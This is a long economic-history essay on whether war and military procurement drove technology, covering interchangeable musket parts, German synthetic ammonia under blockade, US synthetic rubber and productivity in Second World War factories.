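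Metal was harder to cut accurately, as an unusually thorough inspection showed in 1828. Two inspectors examined 100 Springfield muskets made in 1819 and 1820 and measured about 280 dimensions on each lock. They also took five locks apart and tried each part in the other four, making 20 trials for each kind of part. The mainspring fitted in 14 of the 20, the hammer in 3, and the pan that held the priming powder in none. Some triggers needed a pull of 7 pounds and others 27. A year later Lee told his chief that Springfield's muskets were "substantially uniform". He was presumably talking about newer guns, but Malone and colleagues suspect he was optimistic.

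John Hall achieved interchangeable parts sooner, though he made fewer guns and spent a lot of money. Under an 1819 contract, he went to Harpers Ferry to make 1,000 rifles of his own design, which loaded at the rear of the barrel. According to the National Firearms Museum, he worked on tools and machinery for nearly five years before he assembled any rifles, but he finished the second thousand in just over a year. He used 63 gauges and built machines with heavy iron frames, because wooden ones bent under the force of cutting metal. AmmoLand's *John H. Hall Inventor, Machinist & Gunsmith is Born* puts spending on his works at more than $400,000 between 1819 and 1835. More than a third of it went on tools and machinery, three times what the main armouries spent on them.

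A government committee reported on Hall's rifles in 1827. It found that the stocks were interchangeable but was vaguer about the metal parts. It also found that men with hand tools needed only a third more time than the machines to do the same work, which may be why other armouries were slow to copy the machines. Better evidence of Hall's success comes from 1834, when Simeon North, a contractor in Connecticut, is said to have made rifles whose parts fitted Hall's. In 1987 two researchers successfully swapped a part between a Harpers Ferry rifle and one of North's, but a single swap is weak evidence. They also found hand filing wherever a close fit mattered on the surviving Hall rifles they examined.

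Springfield had 382 gauges in 1834 and 754 by 1842. In 1849 its workers could at last harden lock parts before assembling them, which means the parts needed little or no filing to fit.

### What the army got for its money

The Ordnance Department had expected interchangeable guns to be cheaper and easy to repair in the field. Neither happened. Malone and colleagues find that before the Civil War they cost no less than contract guns, and that arsenals and armouries still did most repairs until after the First World War. A musket took about six days of labour in 1810 and 5.4 in 1825. Springfield made 16,500 muskets in 1831 and did not beat that figure until 1850, partly because new models and tools disrupted the work. (Poor management and a shortage of water power also contributed.)

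The army did get more reliable guns. A gauge gave inspectors an objective standard, and the armoury could refuse to pay for a part that failed it. The historian Merritt Roe Smith thinks that George Bomford, who ran the Ordnance Department for much of this time, cared more about better manufacturing than about savings, and talked about savings to get money from Congress. Malone and colleagues think there is little documentation for this, but it would explain why the department carried on when the savings did not appear.

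France had similar hopes and disappointments, so the different outcome needs explaining. According to Alder, the revolutionary government set up its own workshop in 1793 to develop machine tools for interchangeable parts, and Blanc's factory at Roanne outlasted that workshop by more than a decade. This evidence fits badly with a popular account, which Works in Progress repeats, that blames revolutionaries who hated machinery and destroyed Blanc's workshop.

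Alder's explanation is mainly political. French engineers wanted to stop bargaining with the merchants who supplied guns and the craftsmen who made them, and both groups resisted. Napoleon preferred to compromise with them. His head of artillery, Jean-Jacques-Basilien Gassendi, opposed state-run production and thought imperfect parts did not matter if the gun worked. Gassendi staged a test in which as few as 3 per cent of Blanc's locks interchanged. Gassendi's supporters then wrote the official history, and according to Lienhard's summary of an article by Alder, the French military of 1850 had never heard of interchangeable parts.

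In America the Ordnance Department owned the factories, so its officers could deal with the workshops directly instead of through merchants. Local resistance could still slow change. *Harpers Ferry Armory and New Technology* (Smith, 1980) shows that managers there depended on a local network of political and economic influence, which affected how they responded to mechanisation. Workers at Harpers Ferry felt threatened by some of the new machines, whereas those at Springfield seem to have realised that the changes made their skills more valuable. Commonplace also argues that slavery in Virginia held back Hall's methods, and points to the many skilled workers and specialised firms around Springfield.

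Timing probably mattered too. In 1807 Napoleon was at war and needed muskets immediately, so it was a bad time to pay extra for a method that might take twenty years to work. The US Army was small and mostly at peace between 1815 and 1846, so it could tolerate two decades of stagnant output. By 1845, before the war with Mexico, Springfield had most of the machines and skills it needed. War had exposed the problem in 1812, but the army paid for the solution in peacetime. The case is therefore much stronger evidence that military procurement drives technology than that war does.

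The Civil War (1861–1865) then scaled up what the armoury could already do. Springfield added a second shift, bought more machines and made over 276,000 rifle-muskets in 1864 alone. Over the whole war it made more than 800,000, about 11 per cent more than its total musket output over the previous 66 years. Even so, the army had to buy some 726,000 guns abroad in the first fifteen months.

The war changed the methods very little, and Springfield in 1890 worked much as it had in 1860. Its managers avoided new designs that would upset the production system, even when private firms were selling more reliable rifles. This is a case of lock-in, in which an early choice persists because experience and investment have built up around it.

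### Sewing machines, bicycles and cars

Armoury methods spread partly through the firms that built the machines. The Ames Manufacturing Company, a few miles from Springfield, sold Buckland's stocking machines to the British armoury at Enfield in the 1850s. Springfield's machines for shaping bayonets were forerunners of the Lincoln miller, a metal-cutting machine that many industries later used. Civil War orders helped the machine-tool industry to grow. The war also left gun factories with idle machinery, and a former rifle plant in Hartford turned to making parts for sewing machines and later for bicycles.

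Armoury methods spread slowly and incompletely. Of the three sewing-machine manufacturers David Hounshell studied for *From the American System to Mass Production* (1984), two invested heavily in specialised tooling, but Singer relied more on fitting parts by hand. Malone and colleagues think these firms chose methods to suit their existing machinery and their managers' preferences, not to imitate the armouries. Even Samuel Colt, the revolver maker, never reached full interchangeability, probably because of the cost. Makers of textile machinery had a reason to avoid it, since non-standard parts forced customers to return to them for repairs. Bicycle makers outside New England, who had no old gun factories to fill, began pressing parts from sheet steel, a method the Springfield armoury resisted well into the twentieth century.

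The link to cars is weaker still. Henry Leland, who founded Cadillac, was a toolmaker at Springfield during the Civil War. But he also worked for a loom builder, for Colt and for the toolmaker Brown & Sharpe, and nobody can say what he learned from each.

Civilian industry also developed interchangeable parts without the army. By 1809 Eli Terry of Connecticut was making 3,000 wooden clocks a year from standard parts that he checked with gauges, when Springfield was making about 9,000 muskets. In the 1830s English firms made interchangeable parts for locomotives, spinning machines and machine tools, mostly with less precision than gun locks required. Donald Hoke, who studied American clocks, axes, watches and typewriters, concludes that the armouries' main contribution was to show that a factory could work to a fixed specification on a large scale. Malone and colleagues agree, and add that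 federal orders let early gunmakers specialise in one product, which probably sped up the development of gauges and metal-cutting machines. American industry would therefore probably have adopted interchangeable parts without the army, but more slowly and only where they were profitable.

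## Blockade and synthetic substitutes: nitrogen and rubber

The US Army could wait decades for interchangeable parts because it was mostly at peace. A country that loses a vital import during a war may have only months to replace it. Germany turned to synthetic substitutes after losing its supply of nitrates in 1914, and the United States did the same after losing most of its natural rubber in 1942.

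### Nitrates from Chile

Crops need nitrogen, but most plants cannot use the nitrogen gas that makes up nearly four fifths of the air. They need "fixed" nitrogen, which has already combined with other elements. Explosives makers also needed fixed nitrogen. They made TNT, for example, by treating toluene, a coal product, with nitric acid, which came mainly from nitrates.

The biggest source of nitrates was the saltpetre (sodium nitrate) of the Chilean desert. Chile supplied 116,000 of the 222,500 tons of nitrogen that Germany consumed in 1913, according to figures quoted in *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort (1900-1918)* (Travis, 2015). Most of the rest came from gasworks. Farmers were the main customers, and the search for a substitute began largely because people feared that Chile's deposits would run out and disliked its monopoly. But the military danger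 was also publicly known. In 1903 the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald warned in a German newspaper that a power able to close Chile's few harbours could leave its enemy almost incapable of fighting.

### The Haber–Bosch process

The process combines nitrogen from the air with hydrogen to make ammonia:

N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

Four volumes of nitrogen and hydrogen become two of ammonia, so high pressure increases the yield. The reaction gives off heat, so more ammonia can form at low temperatures, but it forms far too slowly. Heating the gases speeds up the reaction but also breaks down the ammonia. A catalyst, which speeds up a reaction without being used up, lets ammonia form fast enough at a lower temperature.

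Fritz Haber and his English assistant Robert Le Rossignol built a working apparatus for making ammonia at Karlsruhe in 1909. It ran at about 200 atmospheres with the rare metal osmium as the catalyst. Haber had calculated that only about 8 per cent of the gas would be ammonia at 600°C, so the apparatus cooled the mixture, drew off the ammonia as a liquid and sent the remaining gas back over the catalyst.

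BASF, the German dye company that was paying for some of Haber's research, gave Carl Bosch the job of scaling up Haber's process for a factory. The company bought about 100 grams of osmium, probably most of the world's supply, but needed a more common catalyst. After more than 2,000 tests, Alwin Mittasch's team settled on iron with a small amount of another substance added. Bosch's steel reaction tubes kept bursting because hot hydrogen entered the metal and removed its carbon, which made it brittle. He lined a steel shell with soft iron, which had little carbon to lose, and drilled small holes in the shell to let out any hydrogen that leaked through. The first commercial plant, which made fertiliser, started up at Oppau on the Rhine on 9 September 1913, almost eleven months before the war.

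Explosives required a second process. Ammonia and air pass over a hot catalyst, usually platinum, and form nitric oxide. This takes up more oxygen to become nitrogen dioxide, which dissolves in water to give nitric acid:

4NH₃ + 5O₂ → 4NO + 6H₂O

2NO + O₂ → 2NO₂

This chemistry was also older than the war. A works at Gerthe in the Ruhr had used Ostwald's version since 1908 and made nearly 1,500 tons of acid in 1911. In July 1914 Mittasch found an iron-based catalyst, which soon became valuable because Germany's platinum had come from Russia. But Chilean saltpetre was a cheaper source of nitric acid as long as it was available.

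### What the blockade changed

In late August 1914 Bosch did not expect to expand Oppau much soon. After the German advance on Paris failed in September, the army had to prepare for a long war. Officials estimated that it would need at least 12,000 tons of explosives a month, about twenty times the peacetime output. The army had captured over 20,000 tons of saltpetre at Antwerp, but making explosives took about that much in November alone. On 8 December the Royal Navy destroyed a German squadron off the Falkland Islands, and no more saltpetre came directly from Chile.

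When Bosch met senior officers that autumn, he had to explain to them why explosives required nitric acid. In October he promised that BASF could make the acid from ammonia on a large scale by the following spring. The state gave BASF a six-million-mark subsidy under a contract settled in January 1915, and production began in May. In April 1916 the two sides agreed on a second ammonia plant at Leuna in central Germany, beyond the reach of the French aircraft that had bombed Oppau. An army purchase guarantee and a loan of 35 million marks helped to pay for it, according to Heise's *Zahlen, bitte! 180 million tons of ammonia thanks to the Haber-Bosch process*. Leuna shipped its first ammonia in April 1917, less than a year after construction began.

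Synthetic ammonia output, in tons a day:

| Date | Oppau | Leuna | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1913 | 20 | – | 20 |
| January 1916 | 80 | – | 80 |
| Early 1917 | 250 | – | 250 |
| Late 1918 | 250 | 400 | 650 |

Ammonia is 82 per cent nitrogen by weight, so at the 1918 rate the two plants would have fixed about 195,000 tons of nitrogen a year, nearly nine tenths of what Germany consumed from all sources in 1913.

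Some of this growth would have happened anyway. Before the war, BASF planned to raise Oppau's output to 130,000 tons of ammonium sulphate fertiliser a year by the end of 1915, which would have required roughly 90 tons of ammonia a day. So in January 1916, after more than a year of war, Oppau was producing slightly less than BASF had planned for peacetime. Such plans often slip, but it is hard to accept Travis's suggestion that synthetic ammonia might have remained just one of many new processes without the war. The effect of the war is much clearer in the nitric acid plants and in the expansion after January 1916.

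Besides Haber–Bosch ammonia, Germany used calcium cyanamide, which was the source of much of its wartime nitric acid. Manufacturers made cyanamide by heating calcium carbide in nitrogen and could turn it into ammonia with steam. In 1918 Hoechst, which relied heavily on cyanamide but got some of its ammonia from Oppau, made 375 tons of nitric acid a day, while BASF made 140. Far more of the synthetic ammonia went into explosives than into fertiliser, and farmers bore much of the resulting shortage.

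Britain and France also needed enormous quantities of explosives, but their ships could still reach Chile, and they did not match the German process during the war. This suggests that the blockade mattered more than the demand for shells, though Germany's long technical lead may also explain part of the difference.

### Muscle Shoals

The United States could also buy nitrate from Chile but wanted a domestic supply as insurance. In 1916 Congress voted $20 million for nitrate production, and the government eventually spent about $80 million on two plants near Muscle Shoals, Alabama, plus the cost of a dam to power them. The first plant used an American variation on Haber's process and never worked properly. The second was much larger and used the cyanamide process, but had barely started up when the war ended, and the army soon shut it down. Congress argued over the site until 1933, when the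 Tennessee Valley Authority, a new federal development agency, took it over and used it for fertiliser research.

The American government had plenty of money and a good reason to hurry, but nobody who had spent years getting high-pressure ammonia plants to work. BASF had done most of that work by 1913.

### German patents in American hands

According to Heise, Bosch went to the Versailles peace talks after the war and helped keep the German ammonia plants open, while France gained the use of the ammonia patent. The US government had already confiscated German-owned patents under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 and its amendments. From 1919 it licensed them to American firms at low prices.

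Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, measured the effect on American invention. They compared 336 narrow fields of chemistry in which an American firm had licensed at least one of these patents with nearly 7,000 in which none had. As in Juhász's study of French cotton, the comparison removes influences common to every field, such as tariffs or better scientific training. After 1918 American inventors took out about 0.15 more patents a year in each licensed field than they otherwise would have. The average field had about 0.62 a year, so this was an increase of between a fifth and a quarter.

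Firms chose which patents to license, and they may have picked fields that were about to grow anyway. Moser and Voena therefore repeated the analysis using all the confiscated patents available for licensing, and the result held. French inventors, who could not get the licences, showed no similar increase in the same fields.

Americans took a long time to benefit. Firms took out most of the licences between 1919 and 1922, but the effect was strongest for patents granted after 1931. Patents often left out what a manufacturer most needed to know. As Moser and Voena explained in a 2009 draft, BASF gave detailed temperatures and pressures in its ammonia patents but avoided specifics about the catalyst, and American firms needed nearly a decade to reproduce the process. In a 1923 court case, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried and failed to make a gout drug by following a confiscated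 German patent.

Losing control of their American patents does not seem to have discouraged German inventors. Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2015), in *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?*, found that they applied for 28 per cent more patents in the licensed fields after 1918, relative to other fields. Ammonia was one of the most heavily licensed fields, with 108 patents. Some of the new patents were probably defensive and of little value, but the increase was 17 per cent among patents that their owners paid to renew for at least five years. Patenting may already have been growing slightly faster in the licensed fields before 1918, so the true effect could be smaller. The increase was largest in fields that had had little competition, which suggests that new rivals pushed German firms to invent more.

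War gave the US government the opportunity to take the patents, but a government can also require licensing in peacetime. These gains are therefore better evidence of the benefits of sharing technology than of the benefits of war.

### American synthetic rubber

Natural rubber consists of long chains of a small molecule called isoprene. Nineteenth-century chemists had made a synthetic version in the laboratory, and fear of war helped turn it into an industry. Before 1914 the Russian government, worried about a blockade, offered a prize for a practical substitute. In response, the chemist Lebedev developed a cheap way to make butadiene, which forms similar chains. In Germany, IG Farben, the chemical combine that BASF had joined, developed Buna S, which was made from butadiene and styrene and was good enough for tyres. The Nazi government paid for its production as part of a plan for self-sufficiency.

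Standard Oil of New Jersey acquired rights to synthetic rubber research through an agreement with IG Farben. Solo's *Synthetic Rubber* (1959), an economist's study for the US Senate, reports that a Standard Oil executive offered the company's knowledge to the US military in January 1939 but found no sign of a plan to use it. Commercial production had increased greatly in the United States and abroad by June 1940, when the government's standards bureau published Wood's *Synthetic Rubbers* (1940).

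Then Japan conquered most of the rubber-growing areas of Southeast Asia in early 1942. The shortage held back American factories as well as the army. In September the Rubber Survey Committee, chaired by the financier Bernard Baruch, called for nationwide petrol rationing and a speed limit of 35 miles an hour, largely to save tyres. It also wanted a larger crash programme for synthetic rubber. (A crash programme spends far more than normal in order to finish sooner.)

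The US government paid for the plants and owned them, while private companies ran them for their costs plus a fixed fee. ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008) puts the number at around 51. The US standards institute NIST states that the country spent as much on rubber as on the atomic bomb. The synthetic plants cost about $700 million, roughly a third of what the bomb cost, so NIST's comparison presumably includes the government's purchases of natural rubber.

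Output of the main product, the American version of Buna S, had reached only 3,271 long tons by mid-1942, but rose to 181,470 tons in 1943 and about 756,000 in 1945. The 1943 figure was still well under half of the 450,000 tons that Baruch's committee had demanded for the year it considered critical. Solo thinks the United States avoided disaster mainly because the invasion of France did not come until 1944. By then the country was making more synthetic rubber than its factories could use, but stocks of natural rubber were running dangerously low. Heavy truck and aircraft tyres still had to be made entirely from natural rubber.

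The delay came mainly from planners' decision to make much of the butadiene from petroleum, in plants that competed with aviation fuel production for equipment, workers and ingredients. Making butadiene from alcohol was simpler and had already been proven abroad. Alcohol supplied 82 per cent of the butadiene in 1943 and 65 per cent in 1944, and some of the plants ran at twice their rated capacity. Solo concludes that nearly all the spending on petroleum-based capacity was wasted as far as the war was concerned.

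### Did the patent pool help?

The plaque text in the Historical Marker Database's *United States Synthetic Rubber Program 1939-1945* praises the companies' "unique spirit of technical cooperation". The companies agreed to pool patents and technical information, which let new operators start work without long negotiations. The patents for making Buna S were royalty-free.

Solo is much less impressed, especially by the arrangements for butadiene. The government paid each producer a fixed royalty of an eighth of a cent a pound, which the producer had to share with any company whose patents it used. A company that switched from its own process to another company's better one would therefore lose part of its royalty, and it would gain nothing from lower costs because the government covered its costs anyway. This gave it a financial reason to keep the worse process. Requests for information also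 went through a single technical adviser, who had two other part-time jobs.

The research record after the war supports him. By 1952 the government had spent $40.9 million on rubber research by companies, universities and other institutions. Yet companies outside the programme commercially developed the most important improvement, "cold rubber", which was made at lower temperatures and wore better. The tyre maker Goodrich had held patents on a complete process before the war and put them into the pool. It told Solo that it had proposed making cold rubber from the start, but officials refused because refrigeration machinery was scarce. After the war Goodrich had little reason to pursue the idea, because its government contract prevented it from keeping the benefits. The contracts may not explain the whole difference, though, since the companies that stayed outside the programme may have been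 the ones that already expected to profit from rubber research.

### Which substitutes lasted

When natural rubber became available again, butadiene from alcohol could no longer compete with the cheaper petroleum version. According to the West Virginia Encyclopedia, the government's largest rubber plant, at Institute, West Virginia, made 131,000 tons of butadiene from alcohol in 1944 and closed after the war. The petroleum plants, which had contributed little in 1943, became the basis of the peacetime industry. At first they needed government help, and a 1948 law required manufacturers to use a minimum amount of synthetic rubber. The government did not sell most of its plants to private companies until 1955, by which time cold rubber had made synthetic rubber much more competitive.

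Nitrogen processes went through a similar selection after the war. The blockade had expanded cyanamide production as well as the Haber–Bosch process, but cyanamide required far more electricity and gave a less pure product. Haber–Bosch plants could sell cheap fertiliser to the farmers for whom BASF had developed the process, and they now make about 180 million tons of ammonia a year. In both industries, governments paid to scale up existing chemistry because they had lost imports, but after the war the plants were worth keeping only if their products could compete.

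## American war factories, 1940–1945

The synthetic rubber plants were a small part of the largest surge in government buying in American history. Government purchases rose from 9 per cent of GDP at the start of the war to 44 per cent in 1945, then fell to 16 per cent by 1948, according to a 2023 draft of *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki's study of wartime aircraft factories. In May 1940, as German armies advanced through France, President Roosevelt set a target of 50,000 aircraft. The economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets estimated that the country lacked the capacity to build that many. American factories built about 100,000 in 1944 alone.

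Much of the increase in aircraft production came from more workers and more factory space. From January 1942, hours worked and floor space in the aircraft plants both grew about 2.5-fold, while the number of aircraft they built grew about 3.5-fold. Total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, therefore rose by between 35 and 40 per cent. The gain is far larger, roughly 250 per cent, if output is measured by weight, because the aircraft were getting heavier. Economists disagree about what caused these gains and whether they extended to manufacturing as a whole.

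### Wright's learning curve

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed a rule for the cost of building one model of aeroplane in one plant:

cost of the Nth aircraft = a × N^(−b)

Here a is the cost of the first aircraft, N is the total number built so far, and b sets how quickly the cost falls. Each doubling of N multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so it always cuts the cost by the same percentage. For a 20% cut, b is about 0.32. If the first aircraft takes 100,000 hours of labour, the second will then take 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the thousandth about 10,800. Savings come slowly after that, and building another thousand only brings the figure down to about 8,700.

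Kenneth Arrow brought Wright's rule into economic theory in 1962. According to Chodorow-Reich's (2021) discussion of Ilzetzki's work, Arrow cited a value of one third for b, almost the same as in this example. Wright ran American aircraft production during the war and is said to have used his rule to forecast costs.

If experience causes costs to fall, a government can make almost anything cheaper by ordering enough of it. But costs can also fall as output accumulates for other reasons. One is reverse causation, because officials gave more orders to plants that were already efficient. Ilzetzki found a strong link between how productive each aircraft production line was in January 1944 and how many aircraft it had built by the German surrender in May 1945.

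Productivity gains from new machinery can also be mistaken for gains from learning. The best-known example is the Liberty ship, a standard cargo ship of which American yards built about 2,700. In 1965 Leonard Rapping attributed the large fall in labour per ship to what workers and managers had learned. In 2001 Peter Thompson, who had collected better data on the yards' equipment and buildings, found that earlier writers had greatly overestimated learning and that labour productivity had improved mostly because the yards had more capital. Management seems to have mattered too. A 1945 study by Allan Searle found that the rate of improvement differed more between yards than between types of ship in the same yard.

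A third difficulty is that methods improve over time even in plants with little experience of their own. In peacetime, this improvement is hard to separate from learning by experience, because the output of a successful product tends to grow at a steady rate. Cumulative output then tracks time so closely that a statistician cannot tell whether a plant's own experience or the general improvement in methods is lowering the cost.

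### Experience or time?

In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) use the war to separate the effect of production experience on costs from the effect of time. Military orders rose sharply, levelled off and then fell, so experience no longer rose in step with time. Their 2020 working paper gives the example of Ford's M-20 armoured car. Ford began making it in May 1943, reached 400 a month in September and had cut production sharply by the following spring. The labour needed for each car still kept falling, roughly as Wright's rule would predict from the total number built.

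"Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?" (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) uses 152 monthly series on labour productivity in making ships, aircraft and Ford vehicles, and unit costs for more than 500 military products. On average, about half of the fall in costs was associated with a product's own accumulated output, and half with a time trend common to all products. If a product's cost halved, for example, each factor alone would have cut it by about 29 per cent, because the two cuts compound.

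This is good evidence that big orders can lower costs, but the effect varied widely around the average. The costs of some products fell steeply with experience, while others hardly changed. Lafond and his co-authors also assume that the armed forces chose what to order based on battlefield needs, not prices. That is reasonable for the military build-up as a whole, but less so for the choice between two plants making similar bombers, where efficiency clearly mattered.

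The result also does not mean that half of the fall in costs would have happened without the war. The common trend includes anything that helped all products at once, such as better machine tools or firms copying one another, and the war may have sped these up too. The data cannot show why experience helped, because research and other efforts to improve a product may have grown along with its output.

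### Aircraft plants under pressure

To deal with reverse causation, Ilzetzki used changes in a plant's orders that came from military strategy, which had nothing to do with how well the plant was run. Officials may have chosen one bomber factory over another because it was efficient, but they decided how many bombers they wanted, as opposed to fighters or transports, based on the needs of the war.

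Britain needed fighters in 1940 and 1941, and after Pearl Harbor American commanders wanted bombers. They needed transports later, as American forces crossed the Pacific from island to island and invaded Italy. Demand for fighters rose again in 1943 as it became clear that bombers needed escorts. That August, the Army Air Forces lost 60 of the 376 bombers it sent against Schweinfurt, which was beyond the range of its fighters.

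Ilzetzki sorted aircraft into six such types. He then predicted demand for each production line (one model in one plant) from the number of aircraft of the same type that all the other plants were making. His data come from monthly reports in which manufacturers had to tell the Army Air Forces how many hours of direct labour had gone into the last aircraft finished that month. The 2023 draft covers 204 production lines, spanning 61 plants and 83 models. Ilzetzki compared changes across these lines, much as Juhász had done across French departments.

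The published version of *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2024) finds that 1 per cent more demand raised a production line's total factor productivity by 0.50 per cent after twelve months. The margin of error runs from about 0.28 to 0.73 per cent.

Without the correction for reverse causation, the estimate is only 0.015 per cent, less than a thirtieth of the corrected figure. This is surprising, because if officials had simply favoured efficient plants, the uncorrected figure should have been too high. Ilzetzki suggests in the draft that officials also steered work towards places with spare labour, which may have had less productive plants. That is plausible, but with such a large correction, the result depends heavily on whether strategy was the only reason that demand moved between types of aircraft.

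The gains were larger in plants that were already short of capacity, an effect Ilzetzki calls "learning by necessity". He measured capacity use by comparing a plant's weekly running time with that of a plant fully staffed day and night. A 1 per cent increase in demand raised TFP by 0.27 per cent in plants that started below the median and by 0.50 per cent in the others. The overall figure falls outside this range because it comes from a separate regression.

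His explanation is that better methods cost money to introduce, and a busy plant gains more from them. Suppose a plant employs 1,000 people for 40 hours a week, each aircraft takes 10,000 hours of work, and a new layout would cut this to 8,000. With orders for three aircraft a week, the new layout saves 6,000 hours. With orders for five, the old layout needs 10,000 hours of overtime at one and a half times normal pay, while the new one needs none. The saving is then worth 15,000 hours of normal pay, two and a half times as much as before, although orders have risen by only two thirds.

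The timing fits this account. The median plant ran at 52 per cent of full capacity at the end of 1942, compared with about 35 per cent before and after the war. In 1943 aircraft output surged even though plants ran for fewer hours, so the extra output cannot have come only from using the machines more.

### What the plants changed

Before 1940, aircraft companies built planes in small numbers, to each customer's specifications. A Ford executive who visited the Consolidated factory in San Diego said that its workers put a plane together "as a tailor would cut and fit a suit of clothes". Carmakers had used assembly lines for decades, but aircraft managers insisted that these methods could not work for a machine with hundreds of thousands of parts. Assembly lines also cost too much at peacetime volumes.

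Wartime orders changed that calculation, as naval orders for pulley blocks had at Portsmouth. The armed forces agreed to buy standard models and have separate centres modify them afterwards. Plants broke each aircraft down into interchangeable parts and sections and sent some of the work to smaller feeder plants. In the median plant, the share of hours that went to feeder plants rose from 10 to 30 per cent. The war therefore spread methods that another industry already used, as Napoleon's blockade had done in French cotton spinning.

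Boeing's Seattle plant, which made the B-17 bomber, raised its output per hour by 240 per cent between Pearl Harbor and the end of the war. Kazuhiro Mishina, who studied the plant, found that its workforce became less skilled over the same period. Experienced craftsmen had joined the forces or become supervisors, and many of their replacements had only a year or two of factory experience when the plant reached its best performance. But managers organised the work better. They abolished the central store for finished parts and kept eight to ten days' supply in small bins on the shop floor. They also divided assembly into smaller sections, so that more people could work on the same aircraft without getting in one another's way.

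Mishina also found that productivity at Seattle stopped rising when production slowed, which suggests that the pressure of new orders mattered more than accumulated experience. Evidence from Ford's armoured car suggests the opposite, and Lafond and colleagues report that Mishina's finding does not hold across their data. Ilzetzki does not claim to settle the question, because current and accumulated output in the aircraft plants moved too closely together to separate their effects.

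Other plants had different problems. Douglas, in Santa Monica, introduced three-dimensional cutaway drawings that people with little training could follow. At North American's plant in Kansas City, 8.2 per cent of workers were absent on an average day in early 1943. Managers gave war bonds to workers with the best attendance and allowed more days off, and by 1945 absences had fallen to 3.2 per cent. Bell built houses next to its plant in Marietta, Georgia, ran day-care centres and bussed in workers from up to sixty miles away.

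Patriotism does not seem to explain the results, because workers behaved much as they do in peacetime. About 4 per cent of aircraft workers quit every month. On the day after Christmas 1943, more than a quarter of Boeing's employees stayed away. In 1944 the United States had more strikes than in any earlier year.

The companies' contracts gave them little reason to save money either. As with synthetic rubber, the government usually paid costs plus a fixed fee, so it kept the savings from better methods. Late in the war, firms that had reached the legal limit on profits, 4 per cent of costs, could even earn less by cutting costs. Ilzetzki thinks ordinary fixed-price contracts would have given firms a stronger incentive to become more productive. But a firm that knew the government would cover its costs risked very little by trying something new, so the contracts could have either raised or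 lowered productivity.

Some of the productivity gain might have come from careless work. In 1943 a Senate committee confirmed that a Curtiss-Wright subsidiary had delivered defective engines, but Ilzetzki found few other cases. He also found that the modification centres, which repaired faults, did not take on more workers when the plants that supplied them became more productive. This evidence is weak, because he could match only a few centres to a single plant, but it does not suggest a serious problem.

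Aircraft plants seem to have been typical of war factories. Thompson's estimates for Liberty ships, quoted in Ilzetzki's appendix, imply that labour per ship fell by about 14 to 16 per cent with each doubling of output. An estimate from Lafond's team for aircraft, ships and trucks together is 20 per cent.

All of these studies follow particular products or production lines, so they cannot show what the rest of industry lost when workers, steel and managers moved into building aircraft and ships, or what it cost to switch from one product to another.

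### Field's case against the production miracle

The economic historian Alexander Field (2023), however, finds in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* that total factor productivity (TFP) in manufacturing as a whole fell by 1.4 per cent a year over that period. It had risen by 3.05 per cent a year between 1929 and 1941, which includes the Great Depression.

Productivity fell by about 9 per cent in total over seven years. Field assumes that without the war it would have kept growing at its earlier pace, which would have made it more than a third higher in 1948 than it actually was. Such rapid growth might not have continued, but the 9 per cent fall does not depend on that assumption.

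Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, chose 1941 and 1948 because both were essentially peacetime years. The United States was already rearming in 1941, but by December it had spent barely 5 per cent of what it would spend on defence between 1940 and the end of the war, and had built only one in twelve of the more than 300,000 aircraft it would build in that period. Figures for the years between 1941 and 1948 are much less reliable because the government controlled so many prices and quantities. On those figures, total factor productivity (TFP) fell by 5.1 per cent a year between 1941 and 1945.

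Field's result depends a good deal on how he measures capital. He adds government-owned factories to private ones, which raises the total by 8 per cent in 1941 and by 32 per cent in 1948. Some of the wartime plants may have been nearly useless in peacetime, and counting them makes productivity look worse. But leaving them all out would add only about 0.9 points a year to TFP growth, which would still be negative, at around −0.5 per cent.

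Part of the explanation is that changing products is expensive. Rockoff (2025), in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, repeats Field's example of Ford's move from the Model T to the Model A. Ford had to refit its entire production line, and its output dropped from about 1.55 million cars in 1926 to 400,000 in 1927. In 1942 much of American industry went through a similar change at the same time. Factories also ran short of materials, including rubber and oil, and those that could get materials hoarded them. Production often stopped and started, and Field finds that efficiency was a low priority.

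### From the B-24 to the B-29

Productivity can fall even when plant after plant is getting better at what it makes. Field illustrates this with two heavy bombers, the B-24 and its larger successor, the B-29. In a country that made nothing else, the cost of a B-24 would fall steadily until production stopped. After a pause to change the machinery, the first B-29s would cost much more, and then their cost would fall steadily too. Costs would be falling at all times except during the pause, yet the country might be no better at making bombers than it was at the beginning.

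Some made-up numbers help here. Suppose the cost of a B-24 falls from 3 units to 2, and the cost of a B-29 then falls from 9 to 6. Each has become a third cheaper. Whether bomber production has become more efficient depends on how many B-24s one B-29 is worth:

| One B-29 is worth | Final cost per B-24 equivalent | Change from the original 3 units |
|---|---|---|
| 3 B-24s | 2 | One third cheaper |
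| 2 B-24s | 3 | No change |
| 1.5 B-24s | 4 | One third dearer |

The B-29 cost about three times as much as the B-24, on average over their production runs. It flew further, carried more bombs and had a pressurised cabin and a computer to help aim its guns. It is hard to say whether this made it worth three B-24s, because the government was the only buyer, so there was no market to test the bombers' value. Wartime statisticians had no good answer either. The statisticians Milton Gilbert and George Jaszi explained in 1943 that the Commerce Department assumed munitions prices stayed constant.

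Another common measure, the Federal Reserve's index of industrial production, has a worse problem. By 1944 more than half of it was based on hours worked, which officials had adjusted upward for an assumed rise in productivity. Using the index to prove that productivity rose is therefore largely circular.

Ilzetzki's and Field's findings can therefore both be true. Ilzetzki treats every change of design as a new model and compares each production line with its own past. This is a sensible way to test whether orders made a plant more efficient, but it leaves out the efficiency lost in switching from the B-24 to the B-29. Field's figures include such losses, as well as problems elsewhere in manufacturing.

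### Did the gains last?

Robert Gordon made the best-known case that the war left American industry more productive. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argued that firms learned to produce more under wartime pressure and kept that knowledge after the war. The government had also paid for a huge number of factories and machine tools, many of which private companies went on using. Gordon's figures cover the whole economy, while Field's cover only manufacturing, but the benefits of learning to make ships and aircraft should be easiest to see in manufacturing.

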